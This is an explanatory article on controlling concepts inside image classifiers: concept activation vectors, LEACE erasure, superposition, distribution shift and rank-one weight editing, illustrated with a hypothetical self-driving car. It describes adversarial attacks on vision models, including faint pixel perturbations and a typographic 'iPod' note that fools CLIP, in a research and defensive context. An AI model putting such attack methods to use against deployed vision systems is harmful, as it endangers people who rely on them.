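# Controlling concepts inside vision models to withstand attacks and changed surroundings

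## How image classifiers represent concepts and how they fail

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "pedestrian" or "traffic sign". To produce the label, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers from the pixels. Some patterns in those numbers track properties that people can name, such as snow, a coat or a written word. Researchers call these properties concepts. Some computer vision researchers try to find and control concepts inside trained classifiers. They hope this will help classifiers withstand deliberate tampering with their input and keep working in surroundings that look unlike their training photographs.

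A hypothetical self-driving car illustrates the problem. Its makers train its vision software in a cold city where nearly every pedestrian wears a dark coat. Because training rewards only correct labels, and a coat on the street almost always has a person in it, the software learns to treat dark coats as evidence of a person. The makers then send the car to a hot country where people wear loose white robes, and the software scores some of them too low to label them as people. A real car uses a detector, which also locates objects, but this example concerns only the part that decides whether a patch of the image shows a person. Carmakers are aware of the general problem. Volkswagen Group's *Training AI to make autonomous driving reliable in every situation*, an undated page for the public, lists pedestrians' clothing among the details that should not cause a car's software problems.

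An engineer might want this model to give a robe as much weight as a coat, to ignore clothing and rely on heads and limbs, or to identify body parts before it can answer "person". None of these changes is obviously right, because clothing is often good evidence. If a van hides all of a pedestrian except a sleeve, a model that ignores clothing will miss that pedestrian.

The usual fix is to photograph more people in robes and retrain the model. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) argue that such data can be hard to collect, and that this is a very indirect way to specify behaviour because models learn unintended rules even from carefully curated data. These problems have led to interest in editing the model directly.

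### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers, using weights set during training, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. The numbers in this new list are the layer's activations, and the whole list is the representation of the image at that layer.

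We can split the network in two at any layer. The first part turns an image x into a representation a. The second part, the head h, turns a into one score per class. If the split comes just before the last layer, the head usually computes each score as a weighted sum. For example, the score for "person" is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, with one weight for each activation and a constant b. The softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities.

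Researchers mostly assume that a concept such as "coat" corresponds to a direction in the space of representations, and no single activation has to stand for it. If v is a vector in that direction, the representation a moves along v when a coat is in the picture. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds on it. The directions of different concepts can overlap, especially when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition), which complicates any attempt to change one concept alone.

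### Finding a concept from example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for finding such a direction. For the concept "coat", an analyst collects one set of photographs with coats in them and another of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting representations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points toward the coat side. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough.

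Having a direction does not yet mean that the model uses it. Kim and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity, the rate at which the score of class k rises when one pushes the representation a small step along v:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(a) · v

They report the share of a class's images for which S is positive. In two widely used networks, this share was high for stripes in the class "zebra" and for red in "fire engine", as it should be. It was also high for the concept "female" in the class "apron", a dependence similar to the car's reliance on coats.

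To check the concept score against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it relied on the caption or the pictured object, and the concept scores closely matched these results. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, picked the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

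The method has weaknesses that matter a good deal when someone wants to edit along the direction rather than only read it. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keeping only concepts whose scores consistently differ from one half. *α-TCAV* (2026) goes further and treats the vector itself as a random quantity, because it depends on which examples the analyst drew.

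Example sets that differ in more than the intended concept are a worse problem. Suppose the engineer compares photographs of people in coats with photographs of empty streets. The resulting vector mixes "coat" with "person", so erasing it would also erase some of the evidence for people. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend drawing both sets from the same class for this reason. In this example, the engineer would compare people with coats to people without them.

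They also prefer to estimate the vector as the covariance between the activations and a yes-or-no concept label, divided by the variance of the label, because the weights of a linear classifier can pick up noise. *ConEx* (2026) takes the mean representation of the images with the concept and subtracts the mean of those without, which is mathematically equivalent for yes-or-no labels on the same images.

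### CLIP and classes named in words

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns to represent images by matching them with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. The model has one encoder for images and one for texts, and both output vectors with the same number of dimensions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in the original runs) and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs.

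To classify an image with CLIP, a user supplies only the names of the classes. The text encoder turns "a photo of a pedestrian" and "a photo of an empty road" into vectors, the image encoder does the same for the photograph, and a softmax over the scaled similarities between the image vector and each text vector gives the probabilities. The text vectors replace the weights that an ordinary classifier learns for its last layer. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched ResNet-50, an established network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

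Wording matters because a class name alone can be ambiguous ("boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete). Better phrasing, combined with averaging over 80 phrasings, gained almost five points. The link to language also makes it easy to look for a concept by name. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) fits concept vectors using similarities between images and concept words as labels, so people don't have to do the labelling.

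Broad training did not make CLIP reliable on every task. Radford and colleagues found that the original model was weak at recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car, both of which are close to the hypothetical task. CLIP had also learned to read words in pictures, which attackers can exploit.

### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. In the classic version the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Let x be the image, y its true class, f the classifier and δ a list of changes, one for each pixel value. The attacker looks for a δ with

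f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The number ε limits how large the attacker can make δ, and p determines how that size is measured. With p = 2, the norm is the ordinary length of δ. As p goes to infinity, the norm becomes the largest change to any single pixel value, so with ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, no pixel value can change by more than 8.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) framed defense against adversarial attacks as a contest with a precise objective. The attacker chooses the most damaging perturbation δ within the budget, and the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even then. This lets a defender state exactly which attacks a model should resist.

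In a small experiment, Kim and colleagues used these attacks to make a network label a picture of near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an almost unaltered photograph of something else as a zebra with 99%. The concept scores of these fakes had a different distribution from those of real zebras. The researchers suggested that such a mismatch might help detect attacks, though they did not think it was enough for a defence. An attacker who knew about this check could also try to imitate the scores of real zebras.

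Other attacks are plainly visible. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced a typographic attack, in which a paper note reading "iPod", stuck on a household object, makes CLIP label the object an iPod. The note changes a modest number of pixels by a large amount, so it exceeds any small budget, and a model that withstands every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8 has no guarantee against it. The attacker needs a pen and paper but no access to the software. On the street, an attacker could use a printed shirt or a sticker on a sign, which passers-by would see but not recognise as an attack.

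The formula has another gap because small additions to pixel values cannot model the natural variation that a safety-critical system encounters (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Snowfall, for example, is not a deliberate attack, and it changes nearly every pixel.

### Changed surroundings

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes each image by a set of attributes, which include its label and properties such as weather or clothing. The paper assumes that a given combination of attributes produces the same kinds of images everywhere, and that only the frequency of the combinations changes. These frequencies can change in three basic ways, illustrated here with street examples.

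- New conditions: some value of an attribute never occurs in training but does in use, p_train(v) = 0 and p_test(v) > 0. The car has only ever met clear air and drives into a sandstorm.
- New proportions: a value is rare in training and common in use, p_train(v) ≪ p_test(v). One pedestrian in five hundred wore a robe in the training city, and half of them do in the new one.
- Broken correlations: an attribute goes together with the label in training but not in use. Coats meant people in the cold city; in the new one they hang on rails outside shops while people walk past without them.

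This division follows from p(y) = Σₐ p(y | a) p(a), where y is the label and a is an attribute. New conditions and new proportions change p(a), the frequency of the attribute. A broken correlation changes p(y | a), the probability of the label given the attribute. Training on more photographs of robes would help with changes in p(a), but it would not teach the car to distinguish an empty coat from a person.

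Moving a model to new surroundings tends to bring several shifts at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that meets unfamiliar driving etiquette, surroundings and weather together. They trained more than 100,000 models on single and combined shifts. Combined shifts usually did more harm, although one hard shift often caused most of it and the easier ones added little. CLIP and similar models performed well on simple datasets but much less well on complex real-world photographs.

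However, a change of location doesn't always lower accuracy. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which a natural shift does lower it. They also considered a driving dataset that involved recognizing objects across different locations, but left it out because the change of location caused no appreciable drop. We would therefore need to test the hypothetical car abroad to find out whether it would fail there.

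### Spurious correlations and the groups they hurt

Most attempts to control concepts target spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a class that hold in the training data but not everywhere. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and one for pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 such correlations in large models that handle both images and text. In one example, a model labels a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

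Networks tend to learn a simple cue rather than a complicated one when both predict the label, and a coat has a simpler shape than a human body in all its postures.

A spurious feature can still be relevant, though. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally defines spurious features as those whose distribution within each class changes between training and use, while core features keep the same distribution. By that definition, clothing is a spurious feature for a car's classifier only if the car is driven abroad. An engineer therefore has to know something about where the model will be used before deciding which concepts to modify.

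Ordinary testing rarely exposes the fault because test images usually come from the same source as the training images. The correlation therefore holds in them too, and average accuracy looks excellent. To find the fault, researchers divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of class and suspect feature, and report the accuracy of the worst-performing group, called worst-group accuracy. The following numbers for the car example are invented.

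| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a coat | 480 | 470 | 97.9% |
| Person in a robe | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |
| No person, no coat | 480 | 472 | 98.3% |
| Coat on a rail, no person | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

The model's average accuracy is 96%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. In a city where the four groups were equally common, it would be right about 72% of the time. Koh and colleagues found a similar gap in satellite images. A model that classifies land use scored 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and they judge it by the lower figure.

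Worst-group accuracy is a better guide than average accuracy, but it is noisier. In a group of 20 images, one more mistake lowers the group's accuracy by five percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having so few images made it unreliable to choose between models or settings. Most of the correction methods they compared also require a group label for each image, which is seldom available in practice.

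### Forms of control

Researchers have tried three ways of controlling a concept. The first is to edit a layer's weights so that the representation of an unfamiliar concept, such as a robe, leads to the output that a coat would have produced. The second, concept suppression, changes the activations by removing or weakening the part of each representation that lies along the concept direction. The third is to use a concept bottleneck model, which must base its decision on named concepts. In *Interpretable Model Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023), for example, a second classifier checks a detector's "person" detections using parts such as arms and legs.

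## What theory says about removing a concept

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to delete the part of each representation that lies along the concept direction. Let h be the representation of an image at some layer and v the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The edited representation is

h' = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how strongly the concept registers in the image. Subtracting (v·h)v from h gives a vector h' for which this measure is zero in every image, because v has unit length and so v·h' = v·h − (v·h)(v·v) = 0. This projection leaves the components of h orthogonal to v unchanged and needs no retraining. Its effect on the classifier depends on how the head uses the remaining components and on how v relates to the directions of other concepts.

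### The car in numbers

Suppose the car's representation holds only two numbers, body and clothing, each 0 or 1, and the head computes

score = body + 2 × clothing − 1.5

where a positive score means "person". A pedestrian in familiar clothes is (1, 1) and scores 1.5. A pedestrian in a robe is (1, 0), scores −0.5, and the car misses them. A coat on a rail is (0, 1) and scores 0.5, so the car takes it for a person.

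Deleting clothing sets the second number to 0 for every image. The score becomes body − 1.5, which is −0.5 for every pedestrian, so the edited car misses all of them. Training had set the constant for pedestrians with two points of clothing evidence, so the engineer must also lower the threshold on body from 1.5 to 0.5.

| Image | Body, clothing | Original score | Clothing deleted | Threshold moved too |
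|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a coat | 1, 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian in a robe | 1, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty street | 0, 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Coat on a rail | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

With both changes, the model gets all four images right, but it misses the pedestrian hidden by a van except for one sleeve. That pedestrian is at (0, 1), the same point as the coat on the rail, so no choice of weights could get both right.

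The edit helps under distribution shift, but it also changes how far an attacker must push a representation to reach the decision boundary. That distance is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. For the pedestrian in a coat, the edit shortens it by about a quarter, from 1.5/√5 = 0.67 to 0.5/1 = 0.5.

That figure assumes an attacker who can push the representation in any direction. An attacker who can change only the clothing could defeat the original model by lowering the clothing number by 0.75, but cannot affect the edited model. An attacker who can only weaken the body evidence would have to lower it by 1.5 in the original model, which is more than there was, because clothing served as a backup. In the edited model, lowering it by 0.5 is enough. These figures are distances in representation space, and the earlier layers determine how large a pixel change each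 one corresponds to.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Information about a concept can remain outside the concept's own direction. In the cold city, a human body is good evidence of a coat, so deleting the clothing number doesn't delete all information about clothing. Researchers check for remaining information by training a reader, a separate classifier, to recover the concept from the edited representation.

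Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear reader can do no better than a constant guess if and only if images with the concept and images without it have the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because, for any convex loss, including the usual ones, a linear reader's average loss on a group of images is at least its loss on the group's mean. If the two means are equal, the reader gives both the same output, and always guessing that output does at least as well. The means are equal exactly when every activation has zero covariance with the concept label.

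Many edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean representation. The matrix W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P projects onto the direction that then covaries with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

Because the formula subtracts μ first, it leaves the average representation unchanged. This can correct the car's threshold. Half of the 1,000 invented test images in the earlier table contain a coat, so the clothing number becomes 0.5 for every image and contributes one point, which turns the constant −1.5 into −0.5. But how well this correction works depends on the mix of images. If 90% of them contained a coat, clothing would contribute 1.8 points and an empty street would score above zero.

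LEACE also alters the body number, because bodies and coats go together in those images: 96% of the images with a coat contain a person, against 4% of the rest. To make the means equal, it subtracts 0.92 × (clothing − 0.5) from body. Without any change to the head, the score becomes

score = body − 0.92 × clothing − 0.04

A coat now lowers the model's score for the presence of a person. A pedestrian in a robe scores 0.96, while one in a coat scores 0.04 and is only 0.03 from the decision boundary. The average score is zero with or without a coat, as the theorem requires. But equal averages do not imply equal decisions, and 96% of the images with a coat still score above zero.

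### When the concept and the class go together

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this side effect follows from the goal of equal means, rather than from the particular formula, whenever the concept and the class are associated. Let β be the share of people among images with a coat minus the share among images without one, here 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Let d be the gap in average score between people and non-people, and assume it is the same with and without a coat. The images with a coat contain more people, which would raise their average score by βd. The averages can be equal only if a coat lowers the average score by βd within each class. A linear score that still separates the classes must therefore depend on the concept.

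The same researchers measured how erasing a concept affects detection, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. A reader's score was the chance that it ranked a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After LEACE, a linear reader's score for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and it detected treated cases less well than untreated ones, much as in the example of the car and pedestrians in coats.

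Their remedy is to remove only the differences that remain within each class, comparing collapsed lungs with and without a tube, and healthy lungs with and without one. This brought the linear reader back to 0.865. In the car example, it would leave the body number unchanged and replace the clothing number with the value predicted from body, 0.5 + 0.92 × (body − 0.5). The unchanged head then gives 2.84 × (body − 0.5), so a pedestrian scores 1.42 with or without a coat. Delzer and Bender advise drawing both sets of example images from the same class for a similar reason. But the gain depends on a strong association. In photographs of celebrities, most pairs of attributes were only weakly related. The gain appeared mainly in the most strongly related pairs, and the planned test across all pairs was not statistically significant.

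Retraining the head can also bring back part of what an edit removed. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. This reduced the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the final classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but widened the gap again to 0.158. An engineer who edits the car's vision model and then retrains its head on the old photographs should expect something similar.

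### What a nonlinear reader can still recover

Suppose that along some direction, images with a coat have a value of −1 or +1 equally often, and images without one have a value of 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE removes nothing, even though a classifier that squares the value can identify every image with a coat.

Real representations contain a lot of information of this kind. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four pretrained image models, including CLIP, and tried to recover 85 combinations of face attributes. On new images, a linear reader scored between 0.538 and 0.554, close to guessing, while a small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903. The place where an engineer makes the edit therefore matters. If it is just before the last layer, only the linear head follows. If it is earlier, nonlinear layers follow, and they could use whatever information the edit left behind.

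Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can prevent every nonlinear method from detecting a concept without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to get close by removing nonlinear traces gradually and measuring how much useful information each step loses. More capable models, whose representations separate concepts better, lost less. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives a guarantee by requiring that the new representation be independent of the concept and that the original be recoverable when the concept is added back.

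Stronger erasers tend to lose more useful information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that general methods often lose a good deal of it, and calls this unsurprising because perfect erasure may also remove other information. Even perfect erasure has a limit when the concept is associated with the class. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a representation that is fully independent of such a concept, but still carries information about the class, must reveal the concept to someone who already knows the class.

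### Overlapping directions and superposition

So far, the body and clothing directions have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that the body direction b, also of length 1, has a cosine of 0.6 with the clothing direction v. A pedestrian in a robe, with h = b, now has a component of 0.6 along v without wearing a coat. Removing v leaves b − 0.6v, whose length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

The edit therefore leaves 0.8 of the body signal. Even with the threshold halfway, at 0.4, every pedestrian is 0.4 from the boundary, compared with 0.5 if the directions were perpendicular. A head that still uses the old direction b does worse, because it gets only b·(b − 0.6v) = 0.64 of the signal.

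A network can store more features in a layer if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. A layer with n activations has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they rarely interfere with each other even though their directions overlap.

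When features do occur together, they can cancel out. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of three directions spread evenly around a plane, which sum to zero. An input with all three features then produces the same representation as an input with none, so no method can tell the two inputs apart from the representation.

In the cold city, coats and bodies nearly always appear together. When the toy networks had room, they tended to give such correlated features perpendicular directions, which would let the engineer edit one without changing the other. When room was short, they sometimes stored only the sum of two correlated features and discarded the difference. If the car's vision model did this, it would have a single direction for "person in a coat", and no edit along that direction could remove the coat and keep the person. Elhage and colleagues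 are cautious about how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Adversarial examples as predictive patterns

The edited car's shorter distance to the boundary matters because attackers can fool classifiers with very faint changes. Researchers still disagree about why such changes work, and two of the proposed explanations are directly relevant to concept removal.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the problem to the data. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of −1 or +1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, E[y f(x)] > 0. It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change δ:

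E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a classifier will learn faint textures that predict the label even if people cannot see them. An attacker can then alter those textures so that they indicate a different label.

To test this, the researchers faintly altered each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a trained model mistook it for another class. They then relabelled it as that class, so a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole set looked mislabelled. They trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they chose the false classes at random, the new model's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class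 had one fixed false label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the faint changes must have contained real information about the classes.

This is strong evidence that such patterns exist and that models use them, but it doesn't show that every attack works this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite attacks that don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a model should also learn good general representations from them alone.

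### Adversarial examples as interference

The other explanation places the problem in the representation. If a layer stores features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images most of the aᵢ are zero, so the sum stays small. But an attacker can shift many features slightly at once, each in whichever direction helps the attack. If 100 features each overlap with "body" by 0.05 and the attacker shifts each one by 0.1, the body reading moves by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the edited car's entire margin.

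Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed in their toy networks, but they were hesitant to say how much of the problem in practice this explains. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions, using networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Training the networks on attacked inputs (adversarial training) reduced superposition. In a pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

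That factor of two comes from toy networks and is not a measurement of real classifiers. Making features rarer also changes the inputs being attacked, although Gorton and Lewis argue that this would lead them to underestimate the effect. In one exception to the trend, vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

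Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. Their small networks compress evidence for several classes through a narrow layer. If the matrix E maps the input to that layer and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for classes j and k, the most efficient push from j to k is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Attacks found by a standard search procedure had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, while random directions averaged zero. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Part of that drop may be because extra classes give an attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

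### How far the evidence reaches into real classifiers

Researchers in these studies could not turn superposition on or off in a full-sized image classifier, so the causal evidence there is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18, a standard network, that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. Because they could not measure superposition directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They took better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition, and the more robust networks gave better reconstructions. This supports an effect of robustness on superposition, if reconstruction quality is a sound proxy, but they did not test whether superposition affects robustness. They also found that strongly attacked images activated 2.8 times as many dictionary features as clean images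 in the last stage of the network. This fits the interference account but does not prove that the extra features caused the errors.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the head of image classifiers. They compared the overlaps between class directions with the side effects of each attack, such as a truck-to-car attack that also raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The narrowest version also classified poorly, with 58.7% accuracy on clean images against 89.3%. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, so ordinary training choices can also produce a strong correlation. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they do not claim that it is necessary.

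The two explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built toy data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, leaving fewer to pack together. The result is suggestive, but the design made it likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the networks were trained to reconstruct their input, not to classify it.

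### What each account predicts for an edited concept

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about most attacks, deleting the clothing concept should do little to stop attacks that change the pixels only faintly, because they work through unnamed patterns that the deletion leaves in place. The model may even come to depend on those patterns more. A coat is a large cue that is hard to fake with faint pixel changes, while the remaining body score could depend partly on fragile textures. Protection against these attacks would have to come from the training procedure or the data.

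The interference account leads to a similar forecast by another route. Deleting a direction removes one feature, but it also removes one dimension. A layer that holds 1,000 features in 512 dimensions goes from 1.953 features per dimension to 1.955, so it becomes very slightly more crowded. The projection also changes how the remaining features overlap. For two directions b and w, the dot product after the edit is

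b·w − (b·v)(w·v)

Suppose the directions for "body" and "wheel" are perpendicular, but each overlaps with clothing by 0.6. Removing clothing changes their dot product to −0.36, so a bicycle wheel now lowers the body reading. Replacing a concept, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they made a classifier treat snow like road, may avoid some of this damage.

The accounts differ on what would help. If interference is the main cause, an engineer could protect "body" by giving it a direction perpendicular to all the others. Stevinson and colleagues did something similar in their small networks, forcing one class to stay perpendicular to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, but this does not show that the isolated class was itself safe. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, a perpendicular "body" direction would still respond to them,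 so isolating it would help little.

Large, visible changes also threaten the car, and neither account helps much with them. Someone might hang up a coat to make the car brake for a person who isn't there. Deleting the clothing concept blocks that attack, as long as no later layer can recover the coat from what the edit left behind.

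## Experiments that rewrite one rule in a trained classifier

The engineer could keep the rule that clothing indicates a person and extend it to robes, instead of deleting the clothing concept. Santurkar and colleagues brought this kind of edit, which changes the weights of one layer, to image classifiers in 2021. They tested it on faults they already knew about, mostly with pictures they had altered themselves, and later studies have largely kept that design.

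### A layer as a memory

The method adapts an earlier one for image generators, with which David Bau and colleagues could, for example, turn every dome in a network's pictures into a tree. It treats a layer as a memory. The layer's input at one place in the image is the key k, and its output at that place is the value v. For a simple linear layer with weight matrix W,

v = Wk

One photograph gives the layer a grid of keys, such as those for sky, road and cloth. Let k\* be the key for a robe and v\* the value that the layer outputs for a coat. The engineer looks for new weights W' such that W'k\* = v\*. Later layers then receive the coat's value wherever a robe appears.

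To obtain k\* and v\*, the engineer needs a pair of images but no class label. Image x shows a person in a coat, and x' is a copy in which the texture of a robe covers the coat. A mask m, shrunk to the layer's coarser grid, marks the altered area. The keys are the layer's inputs for x', and the values are its outputs for x. Each location inside the mask gives one constraint, requiring the layer to output for that piece of robe what it used to output for that piece of coat.

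Many weight matrices would meet these demands, and most of them would disturb other concepts. The method therefore allows only changes of the form

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

- d is the direction in which the keys for the new concept mostly point (their top eigenvector). Here it is the robe direction.
- C = Σ kkᵀ, summed over the keys of ordinary images. It records which keys are common.
- C⁻¹d is the robe direction, adjusted so that common keys barely register on it.
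- Λ is a list of numbers, one per output of the layer. It is the only part that the procedure fits, by adjusting Λ until the outputs for the robe keys are as close as possible to the coat values.

A column multiplied by a row makes a matrix of rank one, which can push the output in only one direction. For any key k, the change in a linear layer's output is

(W' − W)k = Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k)

The bracket is a single number that sets how much the edit changes the layer's output for a given key. Suppose the layer has two inputs and the robe's key is d = (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary images contain 100 patches of white wall with key (1, 0) and one other patch with key (0, 1). C then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so C⁻¹d = (0.006, 0.8). The bracket is 0.64 for the robe and 0.006 for the wall, so the edit changes the output for the wall about 1% as much as for the robe.

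If the ordinary images had included just one patch of wall, C would have made no difference, and the wall would have moved 60% as far as the robe. The edit protects only what is common in the images used to compute C, so computing C from photographs of the cold city would not protect the white walls of the hot country.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested which parts of their method matter. When they let the weights change freely, the edits corrected far fewer errors, probably because they overfitted the few examples. Applying the constraints to the whole image worked better than restricting them to the masked area, perhaps because the unaltered areas then help preserve the layer's old outputs. Edits to later layers also worked better than edits to earlier ones.

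### Treating snow as road

In the first practical test, the researchers tried to improve how well VGG16, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, recognized vehicles in heavy snow. They outlined the road in one photograph of a police van and replaced it by hand with a snow texture. They then edited the network's last convolutional layer so that the layer produced the same output for snow as for road.

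The researchers tested the edit on real photographs of seven other classes, including fire trucks, school buses and motor scooters. They had about 20 photographs of each class, but found only nine of traffic lights. The edit lowered the error rate on several of these classes, although the only training example was an artificial picture of a police van.

Santurkar and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new labelled images. They fine-tuned the same layer, and in a second version all later layers too, on the same altered picture with its correct label. Neither version improved accuracy on the snow photographs.

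An edit that makes snow look like road could reduce accuracy on classes for which snow is useful evidence, such as "ski". The researchers found 246 images containing snow among ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The edit lowered accuracy on these from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images. This drop is small, but it is averaged over many classes, and a class that depends heavily on snow could lose more. The researchers advise against this edit where snow is essential for recognising a class.

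For the hypothetical car, the same kind of edit would apply the coat rule to robes as well. The car's score was body + 2 × clothing − 1.5. Once robes count as clothing, the score for a pedestrian in a robe rises from −0.5 to 1.5, and the car recognises them. But the score for a robe on a washing line also rises, from −1.5 to 0.5, so the car now mistakes it for a person, as it already does with a coat on a rail. Replacing a concept helps when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar form, but it does not correct a faulty rule, and in this case it spreads the error to more objects.

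### Blanking out a word

The second practical test was the "iPod" attack on CLIP. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects, such as a mug and a vase, in three ways: plain, with "iPod" handwritten on a piece of paper, and with a blank piece of paper. CLIP labelled the objects correctly with the blank paper, so the word, not the paper, caused the errors in the photos with writing.

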